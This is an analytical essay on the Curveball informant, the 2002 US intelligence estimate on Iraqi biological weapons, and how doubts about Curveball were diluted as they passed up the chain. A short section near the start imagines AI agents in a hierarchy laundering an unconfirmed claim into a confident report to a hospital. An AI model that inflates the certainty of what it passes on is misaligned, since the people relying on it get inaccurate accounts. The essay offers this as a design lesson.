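# Curveball and the Iraq weapons estimate: how an unverified claim gained confidence, and what the case suggests about AI agents

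## The informant, the estimate and the inquiries

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint written judgment on Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons. In earlier estimates, they had said only that it could have them. They based the change on a belief that Iraq was producing germ agents in mobile laboratories. Almost all their evidence for this came from one informant, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany code-named Curveball, who had invented his claims and whom no US officer had questioned about them.

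A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no biological weapons. President George W. Bush later appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb to explain the intelligence error. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's March 2005 report, compares the estimate with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it found no evidence of a mobile programme. Two captured trailers that the CIA had taken for germ factories were almost certainly hydrogen generators. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004.

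Three other human sources also reported on mobile facilities, but each supplied only one report, compared with roughly 100 from Curveball. One of the three later retracted his statement, and US defence officials had declared another a fabricator months before the estimate came out. Analysts also considered Iraq's old, unexplained stockpiles and its dual-use factories. This evidence had some influence, but the Commission found that the supposed mobile laboratories did most to push the assessment upward.

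### Who Curveball was

Curveball's real name, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, became widely known in 2007 through CBS News' *Faulty Intel Source "Curve Ball" Revealed*. He reached Germany in November 1999, aged 32, and asked for asylum at a refugee centre outside Nuremberg. He told German intelligence officers that he was a chemical engineer and had directed a site at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad. The Iraqi government described the site as a seed purification plant. Alwan said that specially fitted trucks drove into a warehouse there, connected to hoses and pumps, and brewed biological agents. He also claimed he was present in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians.

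Parts of this account were true, which probably helped the rest withstand scrutiny. He had studied chemical engineering and worked at Djerf al-Nadaf, though never as its director, and the plant did process seeds. He said he had graduated at the top of his class, but according to the university record that CBS News obtained, he barely passed, with marks of about 50 out of 100. His former supervisors told US investigators that he had lost his job in 1995, and according to travel records, he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

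The Germans first let CIA officers question Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain why his description of the site conflicted with satellite pictures. In a memo on those sessions, declassified in 2017, CIA officers concluded that he had made up his access to a mobile weapons project. They did not rule out that someone had coached him. Later CIA investigations found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group whose sources supplied other false reports, had directed him.

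Alwan admitted the lie on camera in March 2011, in CBS News' *Iraqi defector "Curve Ball" speaks out*. When asked whether his story was true, he answered, "No, not true." He said he had made it up himself, then hinted at a helper he would not name, and left when the interviewer pressed him for the whole truth. He said he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. Tyler Drumheller, who had run the CIA's European division, thought Alwan had just wanted to stay in Germany. Drumheller's explanation fits the timing better. A CIA officer who reviewed the case in 2002 noted that Alwan's reporting fell away after he received the German equivalent of a green card.

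### From a refugee centre to the president

An informant's words normally pass through several offices on their way to a president, and each office has a different job. First, the collector meets the source, questions him and tries to establish whether he is honest, a step intelligence officers call vetting. In Curveball's case the collector was the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. For the Americans, the BND was a liaison service, meaning a foreign service that shares information. It told them that Curveball refused to meet Americans, and it gave them summaries of the interviews but no transcripts. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) explains that Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, which the Germans translated into German and the Americans then translated back into English.

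Defense HUMINT, the human-source branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, handled the American end of this arrangement. Between January 2000 and September 2001 it distributed almost 100 Curveball reports to the other agencies. Its officers did no vetting. One of them told the Commission that the branch saw itself as a "conduit" and considered a source valid if analysts found his information credible.

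The Commission rejected that view because analysts can't fully vet a source from their desks. They can judge whether his story is consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone in his claimed position, but not whether he ever held that position, what he wants, or whether somebody else controls him. Collectors are responsible for those checks, but Defense HUMINT left them to analysts, who had no means of doing them. Lack of direct access to Curveball made the checks harder, though the CIA's own collectors routinely attempt them on sources they cannot meet.

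The analysts who mattered most worked at WINPAC, the CIA centre that assessed foreign weapons programmes. They compared Curveball's reports with satellite imagery and earlier intelligence, judged the story plausible in early 2000, and wrote papers that drew on it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how managers who approved such papers often had not read the raw reports behind them, and how a senior analyst's draft might be edited without any review of its substance. One analyst's opinion could therefore reach the president before anyone equally knowledgeable had examined it.

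An estimate ought to correct mistakes, since all the agencies work on it. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior officers who work across the agencies, sets the questions and manages the draft. Specialists from each agency argue over the text, and those who lose can record their dissent in a footnote. The draft usually goes to outside experts too. Finally, a board of agency heads, led by the Director of Central Intelligence (George Tenet in 2002), approves it.

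An estimate usually takes three to six months, but this one took under three weeks. Between 9 and 17 September 2002, four senators asked for it, and work had begun by the 12th. A first draft was circulated on 23 September, the analysts met for a single day on the 25th, and the board approved the text on 1 October. To save time, the drafters took language from existing papers, and they skipped both the peer review and the outside panel. The council's vice chairman told Senate committee staff that outsiders would only have formed "an amen chorus". He may well have been right, but they might still have asked how many people had seen the trucks.

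In the last step, the material reaches policymakers. The president receives some of it in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that CIA analysts prepare each morning, and officials use some of it in speeches. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness, "an Iraqi chemical engineer", had supervised one of the mobile facilities. Powell was referring to Curveball, but neither he nor anyone else in the American part of the chain had heard Curveball describe the facility.

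It is less clear how much the estimate influenced the decision to go to war. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, points out that Vice President Dick Cheney was already asserting that Iraq had these weapons before the agencies finished the estimate, and that Congress, not the White House, had asked for it.

### What "high confidence" told a reader

Intelligence agencies attach confidence levels to their judgments so that readers can tell how sure the agencies are. Sherman Kent, who ran the US estimates board in the 1950s and 1960s, wrote in 1964 that an estimate's wording should separate certain knowledge from reasoned judgment and show how firmly the agencies held each judgment. In the 2002 estimate, the agencies expressed "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and "high confidence" that it had biological and chemical weapons.

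The phrase came with no figure, and a reader could not tell from it how many sources there were or how good they were. For example, the agencies were highly confident that Iraq had chemical agents, but conceded in the same document that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. Such confidence can come from evidence or from a long-held expectation that everyone involved shares, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording. The Senate committee concluded that the agencies had presented what their analysts thought as if it were known.

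### The inquiries and what they left out

Most of what is publicly known comes from four inquiries, which did not all investigate the same question. The Iraq Survey Group worked inside Iraq to establish what weapons had existed, and its final report came out in 2004. Its findings are the basis for calling the estimate wrong, but they explain little about how American officials made the mistake.

The Senate committee began its review in June 2003 and reported in July 2004. Its staff interviewed more than 200 people and read tens of thousands of pages, trying to ignore post-war discoveries to see what the analysts had seen. The committee asked whether the evidence available in 2002 supported the analysts' judgments, and waited for the survey group to finish before assessing whether those judgments were accurate. The White House withheld the President's Daily Briefs, so the committee could not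 fully determine what policymakers had received. The committee also postponed to a second phase the question of whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. The Congressional Research Service (2005) records the chairman, Pat Roberts, arguing that the first question was whether the agencies' analysis had been reasonable, "not how that intelligence was used by policymakers". His vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, disagreed.

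Britain's Butler review, also published in 2004, examined the quality of British intelligence. The Commission drew on it, but it bears only indirectly on the American estimate.

The Commission had the best access of the four to the American record. It read the relevant articles from the President's Daily Brief and interviewed hundreds of current and former officials, and its account of Curveball is by far the fullest. It was asked to explain how the agencies had gone wrong, but had no authority to investigate what policymakers did with their work. It also could not settle some facts. Senior CIA officials contradicted one another about who had warned whom about Curveball in the weeks before Powell's speech, and the Commission reported the disagreement without resolving it.

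So by 2005 no American inquiry had published a full account of how political leaders used the intelligence. This limits how much weight one can put on the finding, by both the Senate committee and the Commission, of no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. Secrecy is another reason for caution. The Senate committee's published pages on Curveball were heavily censored, and Prados described the documents public in 2007 as a small fraction of the record. The estimate itself has been released in parts. The National Security Archive (2004) lists three versions, starting with an unclassified paper that the CIA issued in October 2002.

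### Claims that pass from agent to agent

None of these inquiries discussed AI. The comparison is an inference by later writers, and it concerns hierarchies of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. In these hierarchies, some agents do parts of a task and pass their results to other agents, which summarise, review and combine them.

Suppose a hospital asks such a system whether a certain pump is reliable. A research agent finds one anonymous forum post about a pump that stopped in the cold, and reports it as a single unconfirmed complaint. A summariser with forty findings to fit on one page writes that the pump "reportedly fails in the cold". The lead agent sees only that page and tells the hospital that the pump has a known cold-weather fault, although no agent has looked for a second pump that failed.

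Laundering is a convenient name for this process, in which a claim comes to look more reliable by passing through several hands, although nobody has checked it. The word doesn't imply intent to deceive here, because every office that handled Curveball's story could believe it was doing its job. The Senate committee used "layering" for a related fault, in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first.

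False claims often move through organisations, but outsiders rarely see the successive versions, the objections raised along the way and the truth at the end. Much of that record is public for Curveball, which makes the twenty-year-old intelligence failure useful to people designing agent hierarchies. It is a single case, and people remember it because it went badly, so it can't show how often such reporting chains fail. But designers can use it to examine what the sender knew about the source at each handover, how much of that the receiver learned, and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking.

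## How one man's reports became a high-confidence judgment

Before Curveball, American analysts suspected that Iraq had resumed making biological weapons, but they had very little evidence, and UN inspectors had left the country in 1998. In 1995 Iraq had admitted to a pre-1991 programme much larger than the agencies had supposed, with about 30,000 litres of germ agent, and that underestimate influenced what analysts wrote afterwards. They still wrote cautiously about production. In July 1999 the National Intelligence Council noted that it had no reliable intelligence that Iraq had resumed production. A month later, in an estimate on biological weapons worldwide, the agencies judged that Iraq was "revitalizing" its programme, but wrote only that it was "probably continuing work to develop and produce" biological agents.

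### What Curveball told the Germans

Curveball gave the BND a long, technical story. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which later had to check it in Iraq, summarised its main points. Curveball said that Iraq had built seven mobile plants and kept them at six sites, using a real government seed-cleaning project as cover. He said that three of the plants had begun making agent, and he named engineers who had worked on them. In reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee read, he dated the first production to 1997, described spray driers inside the trailers and said that Iraq had made the tanks and fermenters itself.

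His answers reached American analysts only as summaries, after translation into German and then into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that the translation had caused some misunderstandings, though the censored text gives no example. The American analysts couldn't tell what question Curveball was answering, whether he had hesitated, or whether a translator had picked a firm word for a vague one. As late as 24 January 2003, less than two weeks before the speech to the Security Council, the CIA was still asking the Germans for the actual questions and answers.

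Even the Defense HUMINT officer chiefly responsible for Curveball's reports got them wrong. In December 2003 he wrote, in a paper for the Senate committee, that Curveball had never claimed his project produced biological agents. Whether Curveball claimed to have seen them being produced was probably the most important point in the file. The agency corrected the error the following month, and the officer explained that he had misread some of the reports in his haste.

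Counts of his reports differ. *Case Study* gives almost 100. The Senate committee received 112, but another chapter of its report gives the number as 95. The discrepancy hardly matters, because all the reports came from one man and the later ones did nothing to verify the earlier ones.

Analysts found some evidence consistent with Curveball's account. Imagery specialists located the sites he had described and saw buildings of the right kind. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this had looked like corroboration at the time, but that nobody could find the plants themselves in the pictures. Two undated handwritten notes on the letterhead of Iraq's military industry had come to light in 1995, and analysts took them as a sign that Iraq had once considered putting fermenters on vehicles. American contractors who reproduced Curveball's design reported that it worked.

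All this made the story more plausible, and an analyst would have been wrong to ignore it. But a man who had worked at one of the sites could have known what the buildings looked like, and a workable design doesn't show that anyone built it. None of these checks tested the main claim, that Iraq was producing biological agents in trucks.

### From "suggests" to "we know"

Curveball's information reached senior policymakers in the spring of 2000, and that December the agencies used it in two joint papers. In the more careful one, written at the request of the president's National Security Council, they said they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents, though "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that it had, on a large scale. They also attributed the information about the seven plants to a single source and called it unconfirmed. Readers could tell from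 these caveats roughly how much to rely on the claim.

The other paper was an update of the 1999 worldwide estimate. In its key judgments, the agencies wrote that "new information suggests" Iraq had established a "large-scale, redundant, and concealed" capacity to produce biological agents. They kept "suggests" but did not say how many sources they had. The Senate committee also quotes a sentence from that month in which the agencies credited the claim to "credible US military reporting". The next words are blacked out. The US military had translated and distributed the reports, but Germans had questioned the witness, an Iraqi.

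The table below follows the claim from there. Most of the wording comes from *Case Study* and the Senate committee, and the last row from the official transcript of Powell (2003). "BW" stands for biological warfare.

| Date | Document | Wording | New evidence since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | Estimate on biological weapons worldwide | Iraq is "revitalizing its BW program" and "probably continuing work to develop and produce BW agents" | Starting point, before Curveball |
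| December 2000 | Joint assessment for the National Security Council | "We cannot confirm"; reporting "from a single source suggests" production | Curveball's first reports; satellite images of sites he described |
| October 2001 | WINPAC paper | Iraq "continues to produce at least … three BW agents" | More Curveball reports; one report from an Iraqi civil engineer |
| January 2002 | Defense Intelligence Agency paper | "Some aspects" are active; most elements are "probably larger and more advanced" than before the 1991 war | None known |
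| July 2002 | CIA judgment for senior policymakers | Baghdad "has transportable production facilities for BW agents … according to defectors" | One report from an Iraqi major, already declared a fabricator |
| September 2002 | Tenet to Senate committees | "we know Iraq has developed a redundant capability" using mobile units | Probably a report of units on trucks and rail cars, which Powell dated to summer 2002 |
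| October 2002 | The estimate | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons"; "all key aspects" of the biological programme are active | None known on mobile plants |
| February 2003 | Powell's UN speech | "There can be no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons" | None on mobile plants; one new report of missiles with biological warheads |

WINPAC's firmer language in October 2001 had some basis, because the agencies had more evidence than in December 2000, but most of the new evidence was further testimony from Curveball. In December 2000 the agencies had acknowledged two weaknesses in their evidence: it came from one source, and they could not confirm what he told them. The only new material that could have helped with either problem was one report from a civil engineer, and the Commission describes the WINPAC paper as based on Curveball.

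Some agencies were more confident than others. WINPAC wrote in October 2001 that Iraq's biological capabilities surpassed those it had before the 1991 war. Three months later the Defense Intelligence Agency was more guarded, qualifying its judgment with "some aspects" and "probably". In September 2002 it still described the size, nature and condition of any Iraqi stockpile as unknown.

Yet the estimate of October 2002 contains nearly the same sentence as the January paper, with "some aspects" changed to "all key aspects" and "probably" removed. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who did much of the drafting on Iraq told the Senate committee that three rounds of e-mail between the agencies had only added detail and "refined our assessments", but he was speaking of an earlier draft paper that the estimate drew on. Tenet refused to give the committee the successive drafts of the estimate's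 own biological section, so outsiders cannot tell who removed the two hedges, or why.

The word "redundant" in Tenet's sentence seems to come from the December 2000 update, which used it in a claim introduced by "suggests". Tenet kept "redundant" but replaced "suggests" with "we know". No inquiry identified a discovery between the update and Tenet's statement that would justify the change.

The officer who assembled the estimate's biological section worked from existing texts, including a CIA paper of 12 September 2002, written to support Tenet's appearance before the Senate Intelligence Committee, and testimony and background material dated 17 September. The Commission places Tenet's "we know" statement in late September, so it may belong to a different hearing. In either case, the agencies answered the senators' request for a fresh judgment partly with material the CIA had already prepared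 for Tenet's testimony.

### The three men who seemed to confirm him

What the three other human sources had reported was narrower than the word "corroborated" implies.

The civil engineer was another asylum seeker, and his one report came through Defense HUMINT in June 2001. He described production units on trailers at a special armaments factory, in fenced, partly underground buildings. He said workers had to wear protective gear and nobody with open sores could go in. Of the three, he gave the most concrete support for the idea that Iraq was producing germs in movable plants. When satellite pictures of the site showed no such units, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding them. He recanted in October 2003, and Defense HUMINT did not explain to the Commission why he had changed his account.

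The Iraqi major came to the Defense Intelligence Agency through the Iraqi National Congress in February 2002. In his only report on mobile units, distributed that March, he said Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to hide biological research from inspectors. He did not know what the research was, and he said nothing about production. Even if true, his account would have supported a different claim from Curveball's. Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but his report stayed in circulation.

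We know the least about the remaining source, who described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. His description matches Curveball's account more closely than anything from the other two. The Commission attributes one report to him, while the Senate committee attributes eight. The committee's pages about him are almost entirely blacked out, so an outside reader can't judge how good a source he was.

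A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that, without Curveball's reports, he thought one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy parts that would suit one. That was a reasonable ground for concern, but it fell far short of showing that Iraq had such a programme.

### How far the estimate relied on him

In the second sentence of the estimate's key judgments, the summary at the front that busy officials read, the drafters stated flatly that Baghdad "has" biological weapons. In the biological section, they wrote instead that "we assess" Iraq has some biological agent. A CIA analyst who worked on the subject told the Senate committee that, in retrospect, the summary should also have included "we assess".

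The drafters wrote that Iraq "has transportable facilities", citing multiple sources. They also calculated that if all seven mobile plants were running, Iraq would need about 14 to 26 weeks to make as much agent as UN inspectors thought it had produced before the 1991 war. The arithmetic may well have been sound, and a range in weeks looks like the result of measurement, but both the number seven and the belief that any plants existed came from Curveball.

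His reports also supported judgments that had no obvious connection to trucks. For example, the agencies judged that Iraq had mastered the drying of biological agents, which makes them easier to spread and store. They gave the Senate committee 14 reports to support this. Thirteen concerned equipment with ordinary civilian uses, and the only one with a clear link to weapons was Curveball's description of the spray driers. The agencies also judged that Iraq could make its own biological equipment, and the only report that tied this ability to a weapons programme after 1991 was his. The biological section therefore appeared to contain several separate arguments, but more than one of them would fail if Curveball was lying.

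Curveball's reports seem to have raised confidence in the judgment on chemical weapons too, although he had never claimed inside knowledge of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, an analyst told the Commission that his information had pushed the chemical specialists towards bolder conclusions, and that much of their confidence "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence".

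By the end of October 2002, analysts took the plants' existence as given and were uncertain about what Iraq would do with them. In a CIA paper on how Saddam Hussein might use his weapons, they wrote that Iraq "could also use its mobile facilities" to make some bacterial agents. In November the CIA repeated that the biological programme was "more robust" than before the 1991 war. The Commission found that the agencies were still relying on the same set of sources.

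### What Powell told the United Nations

On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council about "eye witness accounts" and "firsthand descriptions" of germ factories on wheels and rails. He did not name the eyewitness, who was Curveball, but said the man had been present during production and at the fatal accident of 1998. He also said that production always began at midnight on Thursdays because Iraq did not expect inspectors on the Muslim holy day. That detail must have made the account sound as if it came from experience.

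Powell then told the Council that other sources had corroborated this account. He said the civil engineer had "confirmed" that the trailers existed and the major had "confirmed" that Iraq had mobile research laboratories. CIA and State Department staff had spent days checking the speech, but nobody told Powell that the major was a known fabricator or that some CIA officers doubted Curveball.

He also said that UN inspectors in the 1990s had only "vague hints" of a mobile programme, and that "Confirmation came later, in the year 2000." The new source in 2000 was Curveball, and that same year the agencies wrote of Iraqi production, "We cannot confirm".

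There were no photographs of the plants, so Powell showed drawings based on the sources' descriptions. "We know how they fit together," he said. "We know how they work." A drawing based on an informant's description adds no evidence to it, although an audience might remember the drawing as a picture of the thing itself. He put the fleet at seven factories and perhaps 18 trucks. The 18 seems to come from multiplying six plants by three trucks each, since Curveball had placed one of the seven plants on rails and Powell allowed two or three trucks for each of the others.

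Powell did have some newer intelligence on biological weapons. He told the Council that, according to "sources", an Iraqi missile brigade was hiding biological warheads in palm groves. When the Senate committee asked for the supporting material, it received one report, dated 11 January 2003. That report did not concern the mobile plants, for which Powell relied on the four human sources the agencies already had when they wrote the estimate.

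President Bush also cited multiple witnesses: "Firsthand witnesses have informed us that Iraq has at least seven mobile factories". In his speech, Powell described only one source as an eyewitness to production.

### The collapse

For a few weeks after the invasion, Curveball seemed to be right. In April and May 2003 coalition forces found two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. In May the CIA announced that they were probably mobile plants for biological agents, and presented them as evidence that Iraq had been hiding a weapons programme. When shown photographs of the trailers, Curveball picked out components that he said resembled those on the plants he had described. This check was circular, because the trailers could support his story only if someone else established what they were for. Prados notes that the State Department's intelligence bureau objected to the CIA's conclusion within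 days.

Over the summer, analysts the agencies had sent to Iraq began to doubt that the trailers were connected to biological weapons. The people Curveball had named as his colleagues all denied knowing of a mobile programme, and the supposed designers of the plants had never heard of him.

The Iraq Survey Group then tested the story site by site. It identified nearly ninety people possibly connected to the programme and questioned more than sixty. Its teams visited Djerf al-Nadaf, where Curveball had worked, six times. He had described vehicle doors at the ends of the main building, but the teams found unbroken sheet metal with no sign that anyone had altered it. At another seed plant, the doorways were too low for trucks of the size he had described. A third site was a pesticide store with no link to the seed project.

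The seed project was real. Iraqi engineers had started it in 1994 and built ten plants, all at fixed sites, after considering a mobile design and dropping it. Curveball may have got the idea for his trucks from that design, though the survey group did not draw that conclusion.

The survey group's findings had limits. Looters had destroyed one site, some staff at others had arrived only after the war, and a few engineers seemed to be withholding information. The group therefore wrote in its annex on the mobile programme that it was "unable to confirm" that one had existed. On its own, this is weaker than saying there was none, but the evidence about Curveball himself was harder to dismiss.

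In September 2003 CIA analysts interviewed Curveball's former supervisors and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret work began. A relative said he had spent long periods abroad between 1995 and 1999. By the end of October, the analysts on the case had told the head of the survey group that his reporting was "all false". Other WINPAC analysts and managers at CIA headquarters kept defending it. In January 2004 the CIA obtained the travel records that showed he had been outside Iraq, and most of the remaining analysts stopped believing him.

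The managers took longer, and Tenet did not hear the findings until 4 February 2004, almost exactly a year after Powell's speech. The CIA's inspector general later said the delay arose because senior managers wanted the survey group to finish first, the agency was still trying to get access to Curveball, and WINPAC's specialists disagreed sharply. The agency had relied on Curveball without waiting for access to him, but it now treated the lack of access as a reason not to disown him. There is a case for the caution, since a second reversal would have been embarrassing if his story had then held up. WINPAC analysts also told the Commission that their managers worried about how a retreat would look to the agency's leaders and to policymakers. The Los Angeles Times reported, from the Commission's findings, that an analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball had lied was accused of "making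 waves" and had to leave the office.

The CIA's interview with Curveball in March 2004 removed any remaining doubt that his reports were unreliable. He could not explain satellite images that showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took. In May the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reports, more than four years after the first and 19 months after the estimate. Defense HUMINT never recalled or corrected the civil engineer's report, although the engineer himself had contradicted it.

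## How the warnings weakened on their way up

Before the war, several people at the CIA and in foreign intelligence services doubted Curveball, one of them within months of his first report. Their doubts reached the CIA's weapons analysts and, in some form, the office of its deputy director. The Commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed them on to Colin Powell.

### Early doubts

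In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist in biological weapons, on loan to the CIA, examined Curveball, who claimed to have been present at a fatal accident with germ agents. The specialist wanted to know whether Curveball had been exposed to an agent or vaccinated against it, but the examination was inconclusive. It bothered the specialist that Curveball spoke excellent English, because the Germans had given his lack of English as one reason Americans could not meet him. The specialist was also bothered that Curveball looked badly hungover, though he knew he had an appointment that morning.

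The specialist mentioned this informally to CIA colleagues, and WINPAC's analysts knew he suspected Curveball was an alcoholic. A hangover was weak evidence that Curveball was lying. His English was a better reason for concern, because it meant the Germans had told the Americans something untrue about him.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*, the specialist repeatedly argued about his doubts with the CIA's lead analyst on Iraqi biological weapons, who told him not to worry because the agency had "multiple sources". A State Department analyst who covered the same subject told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had never heard about the suspected drinking.

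By early 2001 the CIA's Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs human sources, was receiving messages that the Germans considered Curveball "out of control" and could not find him. WINPAC's analysts saw these messages because the main analyst on Iraqi biological weapons was on close terms with the operations division that handled them. Nobody shared them with analysts at other agencies, who worked on the estimate without them. The Senate committee later concluded that the CIA had withheld important information about Curveball's reliability from many analysts who needed it.

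In the analysts' defence, the Commission thought these early signs suggested unstable behaviour more than dishonesty. But in 2001 two foreign services also found fault with the story itself, citing the wall that satellite pictures showed across the trucks' supposed route. WINPAC's analysts set this evidence aside because it did not fit the rest of Curveball's account, which they found plausible. Most of them decided the wall was temporary, since the Iraqis had once broken through part of it and rebuilt it.

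Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had also noticed problems, writing in an evaluation of Curveball's reports that inconsistencies "presently compromised" the value of what might be major intelligence. The Defense HUMINT officer responsible for the reports did not remember the evaluation and could not tell the Senate committee whether anyone had raised the analysts' concerns.

In April 2002 officers of a second foreign service, which was also receiving Curveball's reports, told the CIA that they were inclined to believe a significant part of what he said because of the technical detail. But they were "not convinced" that he was wholly reliable. They listed inconsistencies and found some of his behaviour "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators", though they continued to back him officially.

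The CIA's biological weapons analysts received this message and did not change their minds. In the estimate that October, the agencies described Curveball as a defector "deemed credible" and did not mention that his handlers were having trouble with him.

### The lunch

In autumn 2002 James Pavitt, who ran the Directorate of Operations, wanted American officers to question Curveball. His office asked Tyler Drumheller, whose European division dealt with the Germans, to request access. Drumheller, whom the Commission calls only "the division chief", had lunch with a German intelligence officer in late September or early October. He could not recall the date, so the lunch may have been before or after the board approved the estimate on 1 October.

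According to Drumheller, the German told him that Curveball was "crazy" and had had a nervous breakdown, and that talking to him would be a waste of time. The German, who said he had been present at some of the interviews, told Drumheller that his service was not sure Curveball was telling the truth, and that he himself worried Curveball was "a fabricator". He added that his service would deny all this if asked officially, to avoid embarrassment.

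This was by far the most serious warning so far, since the German had watched Curveball answer questions. It was also awkward to use, because the Germans would contradict it if the CIA cited it. The only published account of the conversation was Drumheller's. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* pointed out that the Commission did not interview the German officials who had handled the case. Some evidence supports his account, though. WINPAC analysts told the Commission they had heard from the European division that even the Germans did not think Curveball was a good source. Pavitt also remembered hearing of the German's remarks, but thought this was probably after the invasion.

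Drumheller said he passed the warning to Pavitt's office, to WINPAC and to the officer under him who covered Germany, whom the Commission calls the group chief. At the time he thought it was "no big deal".

### The meeting of 19 December

By mid-December there were signs that the president or another senior official would soon give a speech on Iraq's weapons. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, had realised how much the agencies' judgment on mobile laboratories depended on Curveball, according to one of his executive assistants. On 18 December the assistant discussed the case with the group chief, and that afternoon her division again asked the Germans for access to Curveball. The assistant then called a larger meeting for the next day to "resolve precisely how we judge Curveball's reporting", and hoped to send McLaughlin a short note on the result.

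The assistant, the group chief, a WINPAC analyst and an operations officer who worked on weapons proliferation attended. McLaughlin did not.

The group chief had given her view beforehand in an e-mail to several colleagues, including Pavitt's deputy, Stephen Kappes. "Although no one asked," she began, she thought Curveball had had "some access to some of this information" but had been "embellishing, a bit" while he needed help to resettle. She wrote that the Germans had "developed some doubts about him" and that the CIA had been unable to vet him, but conceded that the agencies had corroborated parts of his reporting. Someone who read only this e-mail might have thought Curveball was a real witness who exaggerated.

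By her own account, she was much blunter at the meeting. She said the CIA should not rely on Curveball's information, and she repeated what the German had told Drumheller. She pointed out that Curveball's reporting had improved markedly over time, then dwindled once he had his residence permit. The supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any germ production there. She also thought he could have taken some of his material from public sources.

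The WINPAC analyst argued just as hard that Curveball's information was fundamentally reliable. She said it was detailed and technically accurate, and that another informant had reported production units on trucks and railway cars. She also questioned whether the group chief knew the reports well enough to judge them. Both women remembered the exchange as heated.

The group chief seems to have had the better case, since accuracy and detail were weak evidence of Curveball's honesty. The argument based on the other informant was more serious, because an independent witness would have mattered a great deal. But the CIA later discovered that this man was not the direct source of the biological weapons information attributed to him.

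The analyst nevertheless prevailed, mainly because the assistant in effect deferred to her knowledge of Curveball's testimony, although the dispute was about whether Curveball was honest. The assistant told the Commission that she was the "master of" the case and that he looked to her for answers, even though he came from the Directorate of Operations himself. He knew that the Germans described Curveball as an unstable drinker who was hard to manage, but he thought it impossible to tell whether they were right.

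He did understand the stakes. He told the Commission that without Curveball, the CIA would have one other human source on biological weapons, "but not much more".

### The memorandum

The next day, the assistant drafted a summary of the meeting and sent it to the WINPAC analyst to proofread, but apparently not to the group chief.

He wrote that "after an exhaustive review" the US agencies and several foreign services had judged Curveball credible. He gave five reasons, including that American contractors had reproduced the design and that a second émigré had reported munitions filled at a mobile facility. The passages that the Commission published do not mention the group chief's objection that such evidence did not show what Curveball knew. He acknowledged that "legitimate questions" remained about Curveball's truthfulness, but wrote that the CIA could not easily resolve them while the Germans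 refused access.

Further down, in a list of questions and answers, the assistant noted that several services had met in 2001 and judged the core of the reporting reliable. He added that, according to messages from CIA officers, the Germans "may now be downgrading" their view of the source. In the published passages, this was the closest he came to what the German had said at lunch, and he did not mention the nervous breakdown or the fear that Curveball was a fabricator.

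The analyst changed one word, replacing "parked" with "housed" in the description of the mobile facility. Next to the line about downgrading, she asked why the Directorate of Operations had not shared this information with analysts, and whether she could see the new evaluation. The request was reasonable, but odd if Drumheller had told WINPAC about the lunch in the autumn and the group chief had described it to her the day before. She may have wanted a formal document, but the Commission does not mention one she could have read.

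The assistant said he would have used the memorandum to brief McLaughlin at their daily staff meeting. McLaughlin told the Commission that he remembered no written summary and did not recall whether the 19 December meeting had taken place. He did remember his assistant mentioning in passing some issues with Curveball.

But in a first-person reply reposted on the blog Progress Pond, the writer, apparently Drumheller, says that e-mails summarising the December meetings went to aides of both Tenet and McLaughlin. A repost on a blog is poor evidence, and even if it is accurate, the e-mails may never have reached Tenet or McLaughlin themselves.

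On 20 December the Germans again refused access to Curveball, but agreed that the US government could use his information publicly if it protected him. McLaughlin took this permission as a sign of their confidence in the reporting, although they had agreed only to its use.

The group chief said that, at about the same time, she and Drumheller took their concerns to Pavitt and Kappes. She recalled Pavitt telling her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should make such judgments. Pavitt did not remember the meeting, but said he would have agreed that the judgment was up to the analysts. Kappes did not specifically recall the meeting, and neither did Drumheller when the Commission interviewed him a second time. Defense HUMINT had also taken the view that such judgments were up to analysts.

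### The days around Powell's speech

In late January the CIA asked its station, the office that dealt with the Germans, for transcripts of Curveball's interviews. The station replied on 27 January that it was still trying to get them. Its officers warned that neither the Germans nor anyone else had been able to verify his information, and they called the source himself "problematical." They deferred to headquarters, but urged "the most serious consideration" before anyone used unverified information on such an important subject.

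This was a clear written warning, but it left the decision to headquarters, where the WINPAC analyst had already won the argument.

Meanwhile, the CIA was circulating a draft of Powell's speech. The group chief said she "couldn't believe" that it relied on Curveball. She alerted Drumheller and edited some of the language, though she could not recall how. Drumheller said he struck out the Curveball material and called McLaughlin's assistant, who did not remember the call or a marked-up draft.

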